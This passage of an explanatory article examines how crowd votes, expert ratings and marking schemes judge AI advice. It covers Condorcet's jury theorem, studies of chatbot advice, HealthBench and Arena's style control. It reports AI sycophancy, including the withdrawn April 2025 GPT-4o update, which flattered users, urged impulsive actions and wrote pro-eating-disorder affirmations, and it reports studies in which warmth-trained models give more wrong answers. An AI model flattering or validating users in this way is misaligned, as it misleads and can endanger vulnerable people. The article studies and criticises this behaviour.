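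A web search found no recent comparison of lay votes with checked answers on mathematics or factual questions. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), AI judges preferred the correct solution to an incorrect one in 83% to 90% of match-ups on two sets of mathematics contest problems. These results don't show how people who can't follow the mathematics would vote.

Agreement on code is 80% or more, far above the 55% implied by the screenshot experiment. The figures measure different things, so the gap is only suggestive. A likely reason for it is that people can test an answer about code by running it, which they can't do with advice about whether to leave a partner.

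### When more voters help

A large group can be much more accurate than its members. Take a question with one right and one wrong answer, and suppose that each of 101 voters independently has a probability p of choosing the right one. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are. The probability of this is the sum, for k from 51 to 101, of

C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k)

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of 101. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the principle in 1785.

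| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Adding voters makes the crowd's choice more accurate only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If a confident tone lowers each voter's chance of being right to just below 50%, a bigger crowd is more likely to choose the wrong answer, because adding votes cancels out the voters' separate mistakes but amplifies a bias they share.

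A good average can hide this problem. Suppose each voter has a 60% chance of being right on 70% of questions, but a confident wrong answer cuts that chance to 40% on the other 30%. Voters are right 54% of the time on average. A majority of 101 voters would be right on about 98% of the ordinary questions but only 2% of the misleading ones, which comes to 69% of all questions. Adding more voters could not raise that above 70%.

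A shared bias can affect Arena's scores too, even though few people vote on the same two answers. More votes would narrow the interval around adviser A's 63-point lead in the first example, but A would keep the lead and still be the less accurate adviser.

Getting more voters to check the answers can improve a vote's accuracy far more than adding voters. Suppose that only the hesitant answer is right, that voters who check always choose it, and that 55% of the rest choose the confident wrong answer. If one voter in ten checks, each voter has a 50.5% chance of being right, and the majority in a crowd of 101 is right about 54% of the time. If one in five checks, the majority is right about 89% of the time. With one in ten checking, it would take a crowd of about 15,000 to reach the same 89%. Accuracy rises faster with checking here than in the contest between advisers A and B, where both answers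 were often right or both wrong and a check could not distinguish them.

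## Personal advice: crowd votes, expert ratings and later outcomes

The woman whose boyfriend took money from their savings will leave or stay, and she'll never find out how the other choice would have gone. Researchers have judged answers to personal problems by asking readers which answer they prefer, asking trained people to rate the answers, or following people who received advice to see what they did and how they fared. Studies that follow people are rare.

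### Columnists against ChatGPT

*ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023), an early study, compared GPT-4's answers with columnists' answers to 50 letters from ten well-known columns, including Dear Abby and Miss Manners. Each of 404 people recruited online read one letter with both answers, unlabelled, and chose which was more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and which was better overall. The researchers reported in The Conversation that about three-quarters favoured ChatGPT.

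ChatGPT's answers averaged 281 words and the columnists' 142, so the researchers repeated the survey with 401 people and told ChatGPT not to exceed the columnist's length. Its answers then averaged 143 words and again won on all five questions, so length alone doesn't explain the preference.

Participants could not reliably tell which answer came from a computer, yet 77% of them, and 85% in the repeat, said they would want a human to answer a dilemma of their own. They had voted on answers to a stranger's letter without knowing the source, whereas the later question named the source and was about their own dilemma. Either difference could have affected their preference.

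In one letter, a young marine biologist who studied dolphins in Southern California wrote that her boyfriend had to move to the Rocky Mountains for his career, and that she thought a long-distance relationship would be irrational. The columnist began, "What the hell are you talking about?", mocked her for being "so hip, so slick, so wise" about love, and told her to try six months apart. GPT-4's reply called her situation "incredibly challenging", suggested looking for a coastal town near mountains, and said that the couple might otherwise have to put their careers first.

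The columnist is blunt and a little hostile, but the advice, to give the relationship a chance, isn't severe. GPT-4's answer is tactful and leaves the decision open. Voters could therefore prefer one answer for its tone or for its advice.

Only about eight people voted on each letter, so the votes can't show which answer to this letter the public would prefer. Even if every voter had a 75% chance of choosing ChatGPT on every letter, the columnist would tie or win on about six of the 50 by chance. A speaker who showed an audience one of those six could make the columnists look like the better advisers.

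The contest is now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times since 2023. The columnists wrote for newspaper readers as well as the person with the problem, and a sharp reply that entertains a column's regular readers may not appeal to paid survey-takers.

### "The Ethicist", judged by laypeople and experts

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4 with a single columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes "The Ethicist" for the *New York Times*. The researchers used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example, so that voters would be less likely to choose an answer for its style.

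In a 2023 pilot, three groups judged the advice: 100 laypeople recruited online, 69 business students at Wharton, and 17 experts drawn from clergy and academics who work on ethics. Some rated one answer at a time, and others chose the more useful of two unlabelled answers. The table shows the choices, with the paper's confidence intervals converted to approximate percentages.

| Who chose | Share choosing GPT-4's advice | 95% confidence interval |
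|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 59.6% | 53% to 67% |
| Business students | 51.3% | 43% to 60% |
| Ethics experts | 55.5% | 34% to 75% |

Only the laypeople clearly preferred GPT-4. The researchers assigned just 11 experts to the side-by-side choice, so the experts' 55.5% doesn't show whether experts in general share the public's preference. They might favour Appiah by two to one or GPT-4 by three to one. When participants rated single answers, none of the three groups showed a detectable difference between Appiah and GPT-4.

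GPT-4's lead among laypeople was much smaller than ChatGPT's lead over the columnists in Howe and colleagues' surveys. Matching the style may have removed part of the chatbot's appeal, in which case readers in the earlier surveys were partly voting for style. But Appiah may also be a better adviser than the average columnist, and the two teams recruited voters from different websites.

Meincke and colleagues then asked 642 laypeople to put themselves in the letter-writer's place. One group saw only the dilemmas and chose an AI adviser over a human expert 27.4% of the time. Another group read both answers with their sources named and found the AI's more useful 46.8% of the time. A third group read the answers without the sources and chose the AI's 53.7% of the time. Naming the sources therefore lowered the AI's share by about 7 percentage points. The difference between 27.4% and 46.8% is harder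 to interpret, because the researchers asked the first group whom they wanted advice from and the second which advice was more useful. If Howe and colleagues' participants reacted similarly to labels, knowing the source explains only a small part of their preference for a human adviser.

On four of the 20 dilemmas, people who had read the advice favoured the AI less than people who had not. These letters tended to be less emotional, such as one about moving unattended beach gear, and Appiah had told the letter writers plainly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was abstract. Four cases picked out afterwards are weak evidence, but they suggest that a plain verdict can win votes without being harsh.

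Knowledge at Wharton reports that Appiah attributed GPT-4's success to its persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average". An answer close to what most people already think has an advantage in a vote, but on a moral question that advantage is weak evidence that the answer is right.

### Top Reddit comments against GPT-4o and GPT-5

In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared AI answers with highly upvoted Reddit comments. They drew 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a forum about self-discipline, after removing distressing posts. For each post, they took the highest-scoring comment and another that had outscored 90% of the thread, and had GPT-4o and GPT-5 write one reply each.

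The paper calls its 161 judges experts, but concedes that they "may not technically be". To qualify, they only had to report working as a teacher, a human resources officer, a careers coach, or a therapist, nutritionist, personal trainer or similar. Each judge rated the unlabelled answers to two posts on six statements, then ranked them. Each post had about six judges, enough to measure how well they agreed, but the main results don't report agreement. A reader therefore can't tell whether the averages reflect a shared standard or a mix of standards from different professions.

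Judges ranked both models above both Reddit comments, and the gap widened when they considered which advice would help most over several months. One post came from a 31-year-old man who was in decent physical shape but had no job and no real friends. The top comment suggested in one sentence that he become a fitness instructor. GPT-4o offered encouragement and five numbered steps, including small goals, a routine and professional help. The Reddit comment is short and direct but not harsh, so a vote against it wouldn't show a dislike of harsh advice. Length may also have helped GPT-4o, whose answers averaged 191 words across 25 of the posts, compared with 113 for the top comments.

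The paper's summary states that GPT-4o beat GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. The average ratings support this, but the differences were slight. In the rankings, the two models were level for overall quality, and GPT-4o's lead on long-term benefit could easily be due to chance. Kumar and colleagues conclude that better scores on general tests don't automatically bring better advice.

Other explanations are possible. The researchers set GPT-5 to "low" verbosity, so its answers may have seemed less thorough. Judges also found GPT-5 slightly less eager to please, and some may have preferred the more eager model. After GPT-5 launched, many users asked OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, some because of its tone. To test these explanations, the researchers would have to match the two models' answers for length and then vary their warmth.

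Judges gave high ratings to answers they also considered eager to please. Three of the researchers rated answers to 20 newer posts on a seven-point scale. They scored GPT-4o at 5.03 for prioritizing pleasing the person over objective guidance, against 3.45 for the top Reddit comments. They also scored it higher for likely effectiveness, at 5.98 against 4.73. These raters knew what the study was about, but the larger panel showed the same pattern.

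### Well-liked advice that changed no decisions

Readers and judges can only predict whether advice will help. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, measured what people did after receiving advice. They entered participants in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some participants discussed the question in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some did so with another participant, and some had no discussion.

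| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness (out of 7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Agreement with the participant's own view (out of 7) | 5.68 | 4.81 | – |
| Words written by the adviser | 525 | 65 | – |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

Participants also rated the AI's advice much higher for quality. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random participant advised by the AI would give a higher rating than one advised by a human about 74% of the time. Yet donations didn't differ significantly between any of the groups.

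When advisers named a sum, the AI and the humans suggested similar amounts, averaging £36.70 and £35.90. When the researchers gave the model the decision directly, it donated the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, so in conversation it seems to have moved towards what each person already had in mind. It affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. Earlier comparisons, including the one by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, took most of their human advice from Reddit, where people expect to argue. Maier and colleagues' figures suggest that models are more agreeable than ordinary people, not just Reddit commenters.

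The donation results are less conclusive than the paper's title implies, because the published statistics show that AI advice could have lowered the average donation by as much as £10 or raised it by £1. The human advisers were ordinary participants who wrote very little, so the AI's better ratings don't show that people would prefer it to a good counsellor. Splitting a possible prize is also not much like deciding whether to leave a partner. Still, the experiment is a clear case in which people liked one adviser much more, but it had no detectable extra influence on what they did.

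### What happened to people who took the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial, which recruited 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed their own health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers followed up two weeks after the conversation, and the rate was 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations.

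*People readily follow personal advice from AI* found that the advice had no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversation. This doesn't show that the advice was bad. Sensible advice about a job application may not improve a person's general well-being within two weeks, and advice that prevents a disaster produces no visible gain.

The 75% may also overstate the chatbot's influence. Someone who reports following advice to talk to her sister may have been planning to do so anyway. Maier and colleagues could check for this because they had a comparison group that received no advice, and it donated about as much. If chatbots mostly recommend what people already intend to do, that would explain both why many people follow the advice and why it changes little.

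Neither trial compared harsh advice with gentle advice, or answers that win votes with answers that lose them. A direct test would give half of a group of askers the answer that voters preferred and the other half the answer that experts preferred, then compare the two halves months later. Suppose the experts' choice improves well-being by a tenth of a standard deviation among people who follow it. With 80% power at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each half is

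n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the average difference in standard deviations. If everyone followed the advice, d would be 0.1 and each half would need about 1,570 people. If only 75% did, d would fall to 0.075 and each half would need about 2,790. A preference vote can detect a 55–45 split with 780 people in one afternoon, which helps explain why votes are so much more common than trials.

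Longer studies often measure something other than later outcomes. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. The researchers asked participants how close they felt to the chatbot, how much they relied on it and how much they told it about themselves, but not whether their relationships improved. Repeated use affected how competent and useful people found the chatbot more than tailored answers did. Ratings may therefore partly reflect how familiar a chatbot is.

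### Why expert ratings don't settle the question

Experts often disagree, so their judgement is not a simple substitute for outcomes, which are hard to measure. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. All three used the same scoring guide, which covered eight aspects of safety and quality.

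The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if raters agree perfectly and close to 0 if their scores give almost no information about which answers are better. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the usual minimum of 0.40. Agreement was worst on suicide and self-harm, where the stakes were highest, and best on attention-deficit disorder.

Some psychiatrists consistently scored higher than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each gave a coherent reason for their ratings, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the disagreement. One prioritized safety, another prioritized keeping the person engaged in the conversation, and the third stressed the person's culture. Jafari and colleagues think the psychiatrists also differed over how directive a chatbot should be in a crisis, which is close to the question of whether advice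 should be blunt.

Other professionals disagree on that question. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated simulated counselling sessions in Japanese, in which one AI model counselled another. They criticised the counsellor for being directive and for responding to feelings only superficially. Tila Pronk, the therapist who shared a stage with a robot, made the opposite complaint, that chatbots flatter people who sometimes need to hear "stop". The experts and Pronk could both be right about the cases they had in mind.

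Adding experts makes the average rating steadier. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the Japanese study, r was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four of the five measures. Eight to ten experts rated each session, and for an average of nine ratings the formula gives a respectable reliability of 0.69 to 0.76. But a reliable average can still be a poor guide to which answer experts think is best. Suppose one psychiatrist gives a firm answer 5 points and a gentle, exploratory one 1 point, while a colleague gives them 1 and 5. Both answers average 3. A bland answer that each psychiatrist scores at 3.5 would come first, although neither thinks it is the best. The "cultural average" problem can therefore arise with professionals as well as the public.

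Professional training can still change which answer people prefer. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* describes a study by Kim and colleagues that compared ChatGPT's answers to questions about sleep with those of specialists. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers more empathetic and more helpful. Professionals also found ChatGPT's answers more empathetic, but they found the specialists' answers more helpful. The professionals apparently judged manner and content separately, which people don't have to do when they cast a single vote.

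Even so, people who give advice for a living may be swayed by polish. In a second study, Kumar and colleagues had GPT-5 improve the top Reddit comments in two ways. For one version, it looked for gaps and filled them. For the other, it made only the changes the first panel of judges had asked for. The researchers then asked 49 new judges from the same occupations to rank both versions, along with two edited versions of GPT-4o's answer.

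The comments that GPT-5 had improved without the first panel's requests came first for overall quality. They averaged 317 words, nearly three times the length of the originals, even though the instructions asked for minimal edits. The comments edited to the panel's requests averaged 120 words and came last, although the judges and the panel were from the same profession.

The longer version also gave more advice. For the man who wanted to fix his life, it suggested emailing one gym that day and explained how to get a basic qualification. The judges may have rewarded these suggestions rather than the length or fluency. A fairer comparison would include a third version, padded to 317 words without any new advice.

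Experts' beliefs about who wrote an answer may also affect their ratings. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed clinicians compared GPT-4's advice with experts' replies in a Swedish newspaper column. They rated GPT-4 as highly as the experts or higher, and couldn't tell which was which. But they gave higher marks for scientific quality and empathy to answers they believed an expert had written. They may have favoured their own profession, or assumed that any good answer came from an expert. A researcher could test these explanations by randomly labelling the same answers "expert" or "AI".

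## Safety: when a well-liked answer does harm

An answer that most people like can still injure a few of those who follow it. Safety here means the expected harm to the person who acts on an answer. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and cause harms h₁, h₂ and so on, the expected harm is

p₁ × h₁ + p₂ × h₂ + …

An unlikely outcome can dominate this sum if it is bad enough, but a preference vote gives it no extra weight.

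### An answer that wins 70% of the votes

Suppose the woman whose boyfriend took money from their savings gets two answers. One kindly tells her to sit down with him tonight and say how much the lies hurt. The other starts by asking whether she has ever been afraid of him, and tells her not to raise the subject alone if she has. Suppose also that of 1,000 women who send letters like hers, 980 have partners who would sulk or apologise, and 20 have partners who would become violent.

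All 1,000 women vote, and 700 choose "talk to him tonight", perhaps because they find the question about fear irrelevant or insulting. That is a 147-point lead on Arena's scale.

Let b be what each of the 980 gains from the popular answer compared with the cautious one, and h the extra harm it does to each of the 20. The popular answer is worse on average if

0.02 × h > 0.98 × b

or h > 49b. A violent attack is surely more than 49 times as bad as an unnecessary question, so the answer with 70% of the votes is the more dangerous one.

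The vote count barely reflects this. Even if all 20 women in danger vote against the popular answer, they cast only 20 of the 300 votes against it. If they had voted like everyone else, its share would have been 71.4% instead of 70%. Detecting a difference this small would take more than 8,000 votes, and the researcher would also need to know what the share would have been without the danger.

Following up the people who took the advice works better. If 2% of them came to harm, the chance that a sample of n people includes at least one of those harmed is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which reaches 95% at 149 people. For a danger that affects one asker in 1,000, reaching 95% takes about 3,000 people. A developer can check for harmful advice faster by writing test letters from women in danger and reading the model's replies, but only if someone has thought of the danger beforehand.

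### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI missed such a danger when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. It withdrew the update within days and published a short account of what had happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

According to the longer account, the company trains a finished model's behavior by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and making highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Like a preference vote, a thumbs-up records what someone likes at the moment of reading, though the user rates one answer without seeing another.

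OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Neither account gives the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer gets the higher total once

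0.4 × w > 0.2 × (1 − w)

which means once w is above one third. Below that, training still favours the honest answer. Adding a signal that is useful on its own can therefore change which answers the model learns to give.

OpenAI's automated tests before release generally looked good. The company also ran A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare the results with those from the old one. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use suggested that people liked the update. OpenAI published no figures from the A/B tests.

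Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But they had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and some worried more about changes in tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy either. OpenAI had to choose between favourable numbers and the testers' unease. It launched the update because users had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

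By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. That night it changed the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI wrote that the updated model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions as well as flattering people. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. A model that urges impulsive actions could also tell an angry user to leave her partner that night.

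The same update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past chats, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed. The episode therefore doesn't prove that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were to blame. It is better evidence that test users can like a version whose behavior the developer considers unsafe a few days later. OpenAI thought it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. For example, users may enjoy compliments at first but find them annoying with repetition.

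OpenAI promised several changes:

- treating problems such as unreliability, deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- adding tests for sycophancy to its release process
- giving more weight to hands-on testing
- letting volunteers try some versions early
- giving long-term user satisfaction a heavy weight in training.

The last two changes still depend on what users like. Volunteers who enjoy flattery would miss the problem again, and long-term satisfaction data would include little about someone who follows a bad answer and stops using the product. Letting a behavioural concern block a popular update matters more, because a few testers can then overrule a large number of satisfied users.

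### Models trained to be warm

OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its accounts what a friendlier manner does by itself. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), two of whom also worked on the three-week chatbot study, tested this directly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers to sound warmer without changing their meaning. They then trained five models on the rewrites, including GPT-4o itself and two sizes of Meta's Llama, and compared each with its original version on questions that have a known answer.

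| Questions | Average rise in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
| General trivia | 4.9 points |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. On average across the tasks, warmth training raised the number of errors by about 60%. The rise of 10 to 30 percentage points given in the paper's abstract is well above these averages for plain questions.

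The web summary of *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* gives the example of a user asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call the idea a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response" and describe it favorably.

The researchers also added a wrong belief to each question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both kinds of model made more mistakes, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. When a question included a statement that the user felt sad, the gap between warm and original models grew from 7.4 points to 11.9, while anger and happiness made no clear difference. Someone who writes to a chatbot about a failing relationship is likely to express both sadness and a mistaken belief.

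Several checks suggest that warmth caused the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of mathematics and, with one exception, general knowledge, so training had not simply damaged them. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

The result complicates Isley and colleagues' finding that a model can rewrite its finished answer to be more receptive while mostly keeping its verdict. Ibrahim and colleagues also started with rewrites that were supposed to preserve meaning, but models trained on them answered new questions less accurately. Rewriting a finished answer therefore looks safer than training a model to be warm, although nobody has compared the two methods on the same questions. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest training models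 on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies.

The size of the effect in today's products is uncertain. The models date from 2024, and companies may train their own models more carefully. The main tests used factual questions, and the researchers describe their evidence on personal advice as early.

### A colder manner is not a safety measure

To test whether training on any new style would cause the same errors, the researchers also trained three of the models on cold versions of the answers, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the model and the test, the cold models' results ranged from 3 points more errors than the originals to 13 points fewer. The cold models did significantly better than the warm ones in 79% of comparisons.

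A blunt manner therefore need not reduce accuracy, but it doesn't reliably improve it either. The cold versions of GPT-4o and Qwen performed much like their originals, and only the larger Llama improved. The cold and warm answers may also have differed in more than warmth. None of the models learned to be hostile, so we can't tell from this experiment what insults would do to accuracy or to a distressed reader.

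Accuracy is also only part of safety, because people have to act on an answer for it to help or harm them. Suppose a blunt adviser is right 95% of the time and people follow half of the advice, while a warm adviser is right 90% of the time and people follow three-quarters of it. Count each piece of good advice that someone follows as a gain of 1, and each piece of bad advice as a loss of k. The average results are

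blunt: 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05 × k)

warm: 0.75 × (0.90 − 0.10 × k)

If bad advice does as much harm as good advice does good (k = 1), the warm adviser does more net good than the blunt one (0.60 against 0.45). The two are equal when bad advice does four times as much harm (k = 4). At ten times, the blunt adviser still does some net good (0.23), while the warm one does net harm (−0.08). The safer manner therefore depends on how much it changes accuracy, how much it changes what people do, and how much harm a mistake does. The figures for how often people follow advice are invented, but their direction is at least plausible, because Cox and colleagues found that people were less inclined to comply after a direct correction than after a polite one.

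Clinicians don't offer a simple rule for how directive a chatbot should be in a crisis, and even the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study seemed to disagree about it. A chatbot that tells a suicidal person what they want to hear may be dangerous, but that doesn't show that a confrontational one would be safer. It might drive the person out of the conversation before they see a helpline number.

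### Correct answers that don't reach the patient

In medicine, even when a model is accurate, its users can still reach the wrong conclusion. Amelink summarises a study in *Nature Medicine* in which GPT-4o and several other models identified a correct condition in 94% of cases when given a complete written description. People who used the models to work out what was wrong identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who searched the web.

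The figures show that most of the models' knowledge was lost in the conversation. A patient may leave out an important symptom, or may pick the wrong condition from three the chatbot mentions. Two losses of 40% each would be enough to explain the gap, since 0.94 × 0.6 × 0.6 is about 0.34.

Neither a preference vote nor an examination would reveal this problem. A voter sees a clear, sympathetic reply to the symptoms in the question and can't know which symptom is missing, while an examiner supplies all the symptoms. The problem could affect many people. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a figure of more than 40 million people a day who ask ChatGPT about their health.

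### Marking answers against physicians' criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores replies with a marking scheme instead of a vote. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes how 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped build it around 5,000 health conversations. For each conversation, physicians list what a good reply should contain and avoid, and assign points to each item. An AI model then checks the reply against each item. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

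The same method would expose the popular answer to the letter about the savings. Here is an invented scheme.

| Criterion | Points | "Talk to him tonight" | Asks about fear first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds out whether she is afraid of him, or says what to do if she is | +8 | 0 | 8 |
| Gives her a practical next step | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Acknowledges how she feels | +3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sends her to confront him alone without any warning | −9 | −9 | 0 |
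| Total out of 16 | | −1 | 13 |

The answer with 70% of the votes scores −6%, and the cautious one scores 81%. The scheme gives points for kindness, but they can't make up for the missing warning. It also lists manner and safety separately, so a developer can see that the cautious answer would improve if it were kinder.

Many criteria in real marking schemes describe content that an answer should avoid. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's criteria to mark 3,474 of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. About 30% of the 41,180 criteria were of this kind, and a typical summary was marked against 12 criteria.

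Marking also has weaknesses. A physician who gave the warning 2 points instead of 8 would get a different result. A marking scheme also covers only the dangers its writer foresaw, and an average mark, like an average vote, can hide a rare disaster. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that models' scores fell by about a third when HealthBench measured worst-case performance instead of the average, although the paper covers only models from 2025 or earlier.

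### How far physicians agree

To check HealthBench's marking, physicians applied 34 widely shared criteria to models' answers. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the resulting 60,896 cases where at least two physicians had independently judged whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them.

Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because physicians marked a criterion as met 77% of the time. Two people who did so at random would disagree in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35%, of cases. Pairs of physicians actually disagreed in about 22%, which gives a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.38. The two programmers who judged code for *BigCodeArena* reached 0.67, though they chose between whole programs they could run.

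Little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences in strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, while 81.8% was explained by neither the physician nor the criterion. By contrast, some of the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study scored consistently higher than others. A yes-or-no question about one point may leave less room for a personal standard than a five-point scale.

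Physicians disagreed most about whether the chatbot had asked for the information it needed (30.0% of cases) and about emergency referrals (25.8%). Missing information in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a dispute, while real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. For example, if physicians would otherwise have split on 20% of cases, missing information would raise that to about 39%. Test writers could therefore reduce disagreement by filling in the missing details, but the test would be less like a real conversation, where patients often leave out such details.

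*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark built on the same principle, found a similar weakness. Its physicians often disagreed about answers that were broadly plausible but didn't say when to seek emergency care or who should not take a drug. Such omissions are easy to miss, probably more so for lay voters than for physicians.

Disagreements over single criteria can add up. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), two physicians marked answers in a Japanese version of HealthBench, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.51. The resulting total scores differed by an average of about 24 points out of 100 per answer. These differences partly cancel out over hundreds of conversations, so the method is much better at comparing models than at certifying one answer as safe.

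The AI marker seems to be about as reliable as a physician. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), the GPT-4.1 model that marks HealthBench agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of seven subject areas, and was never in the bottom third. But the physicians it matches often disagree with each other. A conflict of interest is also possible when a model marks other models from the same company. *JHealthBench-L* uses a marker from Alibaba's Qwen family, and reports a second marker's ranking for Alibaba's models.

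### Scores in late 2026

*InclusionMed* (2026) tested 22 recent models on HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help with their work. Each model answered every conversation eight times. The scoring deducts points for long answers. The table shows five of the ten models that did best overall on InclusionMed's five medical tests, and the median for all ten.

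| Model | Patient communication | Safety and ethics | Psychiatry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 | 62.5 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 58.9 | 64.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.4 | 51.0 | 53.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 78.3 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.4 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Median of the ten | 69.1 | 48.8 | 49.4 |

All ten models did best on patient communication. They differed most on safety and ethics, where GPT-6 Astra scored almost three times as high as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

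Across the ten models, those that communicated better also tended to be safer, with a correlation of about 0.73 between the two scores. But Kimi K3.1 Pro came third for communication and seventh for safety, while Gemini 4 Argon came seventh for communication and fourth for safety. A buyer who judged Kimi by how well it explains things to patients would overestimate its safety.

The columns cover different tasks, so the lower safety scores may partly reflect harder questions or stricter criteria. Answers also lose points for harmless omissions, so a score of 49 doesn't mean that half the answers are dangerous. Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, a page that collects published results, lists an overall score of only 43.7 for answers written by physicians, compared with 48.1 for the older GPT-5.4.

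These scores describe how models answer clinicians, who can recognise a bad answer more easily than patients can. *InclusionMed* left out the original HealthBench, which includes conversations with the public, because it no longer separated current models well. None of the five remaining tests is mainly about helping patients, so the rankings don't show which chatbot is safest for them to ask.

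## How a leaderboard corrects votes for style

Graders using a marking scheme can score kindness and safety separately, but a vote records only which answer won. Arena therefore tries to separate style from content after people have voted. Its method, style control, estimates how much length and formatting influence votes, then ranks the models as if their answers had the same length and formatting.

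### Adding style to the regression

In the basic Bradley-Terry model, A's chance of beating B depends only on the two models' strengths, a and b. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four differences between the answers: their length in tokens (the word fragments that models process) and their numbers of headings, bold phrases and list items. The formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

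where each z is a difference in style and each γ is the pull of that feature on votes. For length, z starts as

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Twenty extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then normalises the results so the four features are comparable. LMSYS doesn't define this step in the post, but the usual method is to divide by the standard deviation.

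A computer then finds the combination of strengths and pulls that makes the actual votes most probable. Arena ranks the models by strength alone, which is equivalent to setting every z to zero.

| Feature | Pull when all four are included | Pull when length is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 |

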